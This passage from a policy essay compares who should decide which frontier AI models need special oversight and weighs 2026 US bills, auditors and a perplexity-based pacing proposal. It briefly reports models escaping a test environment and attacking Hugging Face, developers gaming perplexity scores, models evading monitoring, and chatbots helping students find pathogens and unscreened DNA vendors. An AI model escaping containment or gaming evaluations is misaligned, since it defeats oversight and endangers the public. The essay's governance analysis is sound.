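The California committee's analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also helped them find companies that might make DNA without screening the order. To test screening, authorised inspectors could place harmless orders that it should catch and count how many companies filled them. Even if 38 of 40 companies refused, an attacker could still order from one of the other two.

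The supervisors' own competence is the hardest part to measure, and an agency can easily just assert it, as the Federal Reserve's announcement shows. An agency could test its staff by giving them several older models without the evaluation results and asking which had reached a dangerous level of ability. Staff who could not identify those models would not be ready to supervise such models with ordinary methods.

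In the EU, the scientific panel could set and mark this exercise. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel already advises on how to classify models, and the European Commission lists capability evaluation and compute measurement among its members' skills. But members serve renewable terms of 24 months, and the people who pass the test may not be the ones who later have to recognise a problem, so a regulator would need to repeat it as staff changed.

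Someone also has to keep watching after a model leaves special oversight, because a new tool can make an old model dangerous again. The code's drafters complained that no one at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and asked for a unit to do it. Without one, the office could end special oversight of a model and never learn that it should be restored.

The regulator need not lift all of Heron's special requirements at once. If repeated tests gave the same results and Heron's tools had not changed, the regulator could drop the regular evaluations first and keep incident reporting. The requirement to protect Heron's parameters from theft could end once an equally capable open-weight model was available to everyone. The ability would be just as dangerous, but protecting the parameters would no longer keep it from anyone.

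Some abilities might never meet the criteria for ending special treatment. If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen and no outside defence reliably stops the attempt, another ten years of familiarity will not make that ability safer. Its developer would need permanent duties based on the danger rather than the novelty, much as makers of explosives have.

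## Proposals for dividing the decision

Few proposals give the whole classification decision to one body. The main disagreement is over who should make the final decision on a particular model.

### Legislatures

How much risk the public should accept and how much developers should pay to reduce it are political questions. Elected legislators have the best claim to decide both, because voters can remove them from office. They are less well placed to choose technical thresholds. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), US Senator Adam Schiff writes that he has spent four years learning about AI and is still "far from an expert".

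Legislation is also slow. The states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP dates from a 2023 executive order. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model to exceed it was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, almost a year before California's law took effect.

Legislators can avoid much of this delay by setting the law's purpose and duties and letting another body change the figures. But they still have to pass the law. Schiff warns that when Congress did nothing about social media, it left the companies to regulate themselves.

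### A regulator that keeps the definition current

Maldonado, of the Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, define frontier models. CAISI would consult industry, base the definition on the capabilities that create the risks, and update it regularly. A single federal definition would also reduce the chance that state definitions diverge.

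If CAISI covered any model that at least doubled people's scores on a weapons-planning exercise, then going by Anthropic's uplift trial, the definition would have included Claude Opus 4 but not Claude Sonnet 4, which multiplied scores by about 1.7. Coverage would not have depended on compute, so a developer could not have avoided it through distillation. But the trial's margins of error were wide enough that Sonnet 4's true figure could have been above two.

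The drawback is that a developer could not know before training whether the definition would cover its model. CAISI would also have to test a model before classifying it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's policy blueprint, warns that required assessments will be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. CAISI could reduce the work by choosing which models to test based on compute or spending, then deciding which of those stay under special oversight based on their capabilities.

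### Regulating developers instead of models

Developers know their models best and can act fastest, but they lose money when they classify a model strictly. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A law can still use what developers know by requiring them to test and report. It would also let them add safeguards on their own authority, but not remove any.

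Another approach is to classify the developer instead of the model. A company lasts longer than any of its models, so no one would have to decide whether each update or distilled version was new. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives two further reasons: risk also depends on a company's hardware and governance, and a model can do harm without reaching the market.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, takes this approach in its July 2026 text. Licensed evaluators would assess the safety framework and governance of each "very large frontier developer". The bill also defines a developer's AI spending broadly, to include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. A threshold based on this spending would combine what Larkfield spent on its teacher model, distilled student and reward models, so nobody would have to decide which operations belonged to which model.

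A draft statute by Dean W. Ball includes a threshold that a developer meets by averaging 25 million monthly users in the United States over the previous 12 months, counting similar products and affiliated companies together. The threshold is easy to check, but it would lag behind a fast-growing service. A new chatbot that gained 5 million users every month would have 25 million after five months, but its 12-month average would not pass 25 million until the eleventh month, when it had 55 million users. The threshold would also miss a developer that used its best model only internally or, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, gave it to a few partners.

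Any threshold based on a company's size can miss a small company with a dangerous model. A regulator would therefore still need the power to designate individual models.

### Independent evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a profession of private auditors who could examine a model's internal workings, training process and compute records, and interview staff. They would choose their own tests instead of confirming the results of tests the company picked. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each conclusion would list its assumptions and lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true. For example, a finding that Heron was safe without a search tool would lapse when Larkfield added one.

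The obvious weakness is that developers could pay their own evaluators. Anthropic's draft federal bill would allow this as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But an evaluator that earns $5 million a year from Larkfield may still fear losing the contract after a harsh report. The suspiciously favourable results of New York's hiring audits are a reason to take this risk seriously.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. These measures would help, but having a regulator assign the auditor would address the conflict of interest more directly.

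Demand for auditors may grow faster than the supply of good ones. In early December the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

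### Courts

Courts do not depend on developers for income, and judges have to give reasons for their decisions. Courts can also hold a developer liable for harm whether or not anyone has classified its model, which gives the developer a reason to be careful with models that the criteria miss.

However, liability usually comes after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Judges also depend on experts to explain the evidence, and court cases are slow. MetLife's case against its designation took 15 months. Courts are therefore better suited to reviewing an official's decision than to making the first one. Liability can support the other methods, but legislators would have to write a usable standard. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's blueprint for stating liability as a single principle without providing such a standard.

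The five candidates have very different strengths:

| | Knowledge | Incentives | Speed | Legitimacy | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Low | Answers to voters, but open to lobbying | Years | High | A few decisions |
| Technical regulator | Good with access | Public duty, but open to political pressure | Weeks or months | Delegated by legislators | Limited by staff |
| Developer | Highest | Loses sales by being strict | Days | Low | High |
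| Independent evaluator | Good with access | Depends on who pays | Weeks | Depends on accreditation | Small so far |
| Court | Low without experts | Independent | Months or years | High | A few cases |

### The federal proposals of 2026

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a nearly 300-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft copied much of the states' approach, but FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that it covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The draft also defined reportable incidents more broadly, so a developer might have to report an incident even if nobody was hurt.

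Critics objected to the draft for opposite reasons. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* argued that the draft would let the government see what developers were doing but not stop a release, even after a bad audit. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

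Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill partly met both objections. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, explained that it included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, and that it would override only new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally sponsored the revised version so far.

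Hashim and colleagues compare the three major bills now in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent evaluators, whom developers may pay |
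| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Federal safety standards, with tests before internal or public use | Periodic evaluation |
| Who can block a model | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary | The government, if the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
| State laws | Stronger ones remain | Stronger ones remain | Stronger ones remain | Overrides some |

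Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the compute used for leading models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, it will be 8 to 11 times larger by then.

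Anthropic's draft bill limits the government's power to block a model more than the other proposals do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) states that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government would have to prove this in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

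Safety advocates think this test is too demanding. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the test could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Suppose evaluators find that Heron can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The danger is serious, but nobody knows of an amateur who is about to try, so Larkfield could argue that the risk is not imminent. By the time the government had evidence of a plot, people might already have copies of the model.

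A demanding test protects developers from an official who wants to block a model for political reasons. But a law could offer that protection by requiring published evidence of a dangerous capability, without also requiring proof that someone will use it soon. Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, makes the opposite complaint about the draft's threshold of 10^25 operations, objecting that it would cover start-ups. If a run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, the estimate cited earlier, a run of 10^25 might cost about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A minimum level of total AI spending would exempt most of these companies and, unlike a revenue threshold, would cover a large developer with no sales.

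### The dispute over perplexity

If the government or the developers themselves want to limit the growth of capabilities, they need a way to measure it that rivals will accept. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers take a text the model has not seen and record the probability (p) that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

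loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss, a score on which lower is better, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

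Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified goal. Developers measure the score after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient training method. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

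The measure would have given a clear signal this year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit 0.05 below the current loss would have been more than two years away at the earlier rate, but was about four months away at the later one.

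Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them: loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the measured loss through their choice of training method or test format, and a limit could lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

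The first drawback is easy to see in scores from Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which OpenAI once described as "not a frontier model", but allowed the more capable o3.

Each developer also tests on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. They worry more that developers would game it. A developer could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and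 its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended. They still support the proposal, because it would slow development for a time and developers could improve the standard later.

Pachocki never proposed relying on perplexity alone, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Kaplan would also measure general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside companies, whereas The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in Pachocki's essay or in a later one by OpenAI's leaders. Perplexity could help a regulator decide which models to test first, but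 a model with an unremarkable score might still need special oversight.

### A layered design

These proposals can be combined so that each body does the part it is best suited to. Larkfield's distilled student model is a good test case because its official total of 3.4 × 10^24 operations is below every current legal threshold for special oversight.

The first layer is a trigger that is easy to apply. Suppose a law covers any developer that has ever trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, or has spent more than $100 million on AI development in the past year. Larkfield's unreleased teacher model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, so Larkfield is covered and must notify the regulator before it puts any new general-purpose model into ordinary use, inside or outside the company. Larkfield also has some permanent duties, such as reporting incidents and protecting its models from theft,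 regardless of later test results.

Larkfield notifies the regulator about the student model on March 1. The regulator assigns an accredited evaluator and pays it from a fee on all covered developers, so Larkfield cannot choose a lenient evaluator or threaten to replace a strict one. The evaluator has 30 days to test the model, with tools and several attempts at each task, and compare the results with those of the last Larkfield model that had a full assessment.

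An official then has until April 14 to classify the model and publish the reasons, leaving out details that would help someone build a weapon. Suppose the evaluator found that the model more than doubled novices' scores on a weapons-planning exercise. The official places it under special oversight, and Larkfield may release it only with strong safeguards against biological misuse. If the official misses the deadline, Larkfield may release the model with the same safeguards, so a staff shortage would not prevent the release or exempt the model from safeguards. The regulator could still block a release in an emergency.

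Larkfield can appeal to a panel of technical experts, which must rule within 60 days, by June 13, and after that to a court. The duties continue during the appeal. If they cost $50,000 a day and Larkfield wins after 60 days, it will have spent $3 million unnecessarily. That expense is worthwhile if the duties reduce the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe during those 60 days by more than 0.3 percentage points. This seems reasonable for a model that has just done badly on a weapons test. The expense would be harder to justify for a model that failed only a general benchmark, so the regulator could refund part of the fee when a developer wins.

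### Where the design could still fail

A small company could spend $30 million improving an open-weight model without meeting the trigger. The regulator could still designate the resulting model, but only after finding it.

The evaluator could also miss an ability. Sending some models to a second evaluator would catch individual mistakes but not an error that every evaluator shares, a problem that also arises with banks' risk estimates.

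Staffing would be a constant problem. If 30 developers each submitted four models a year and each assessment took five people one month, the country would need 50 full-time evaluators. That is more than the whole safety team at the EU's AI Office, and developers can usually pay evaluators more.

Officials could favour some companies or punish others. A court could examine their published reasons, but the public could not check a decision that depended mainly on secret evidence about weapons. A court might suspend the duties during an appeal despite the general rule, particularly if Larkfield showed that the duties would cause it lasting harm.

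Testing can be dangerous. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Under this design, models at that stage would not yet have a classification, so containment rules would have to apply from the start of training to every developer that met the trigger.
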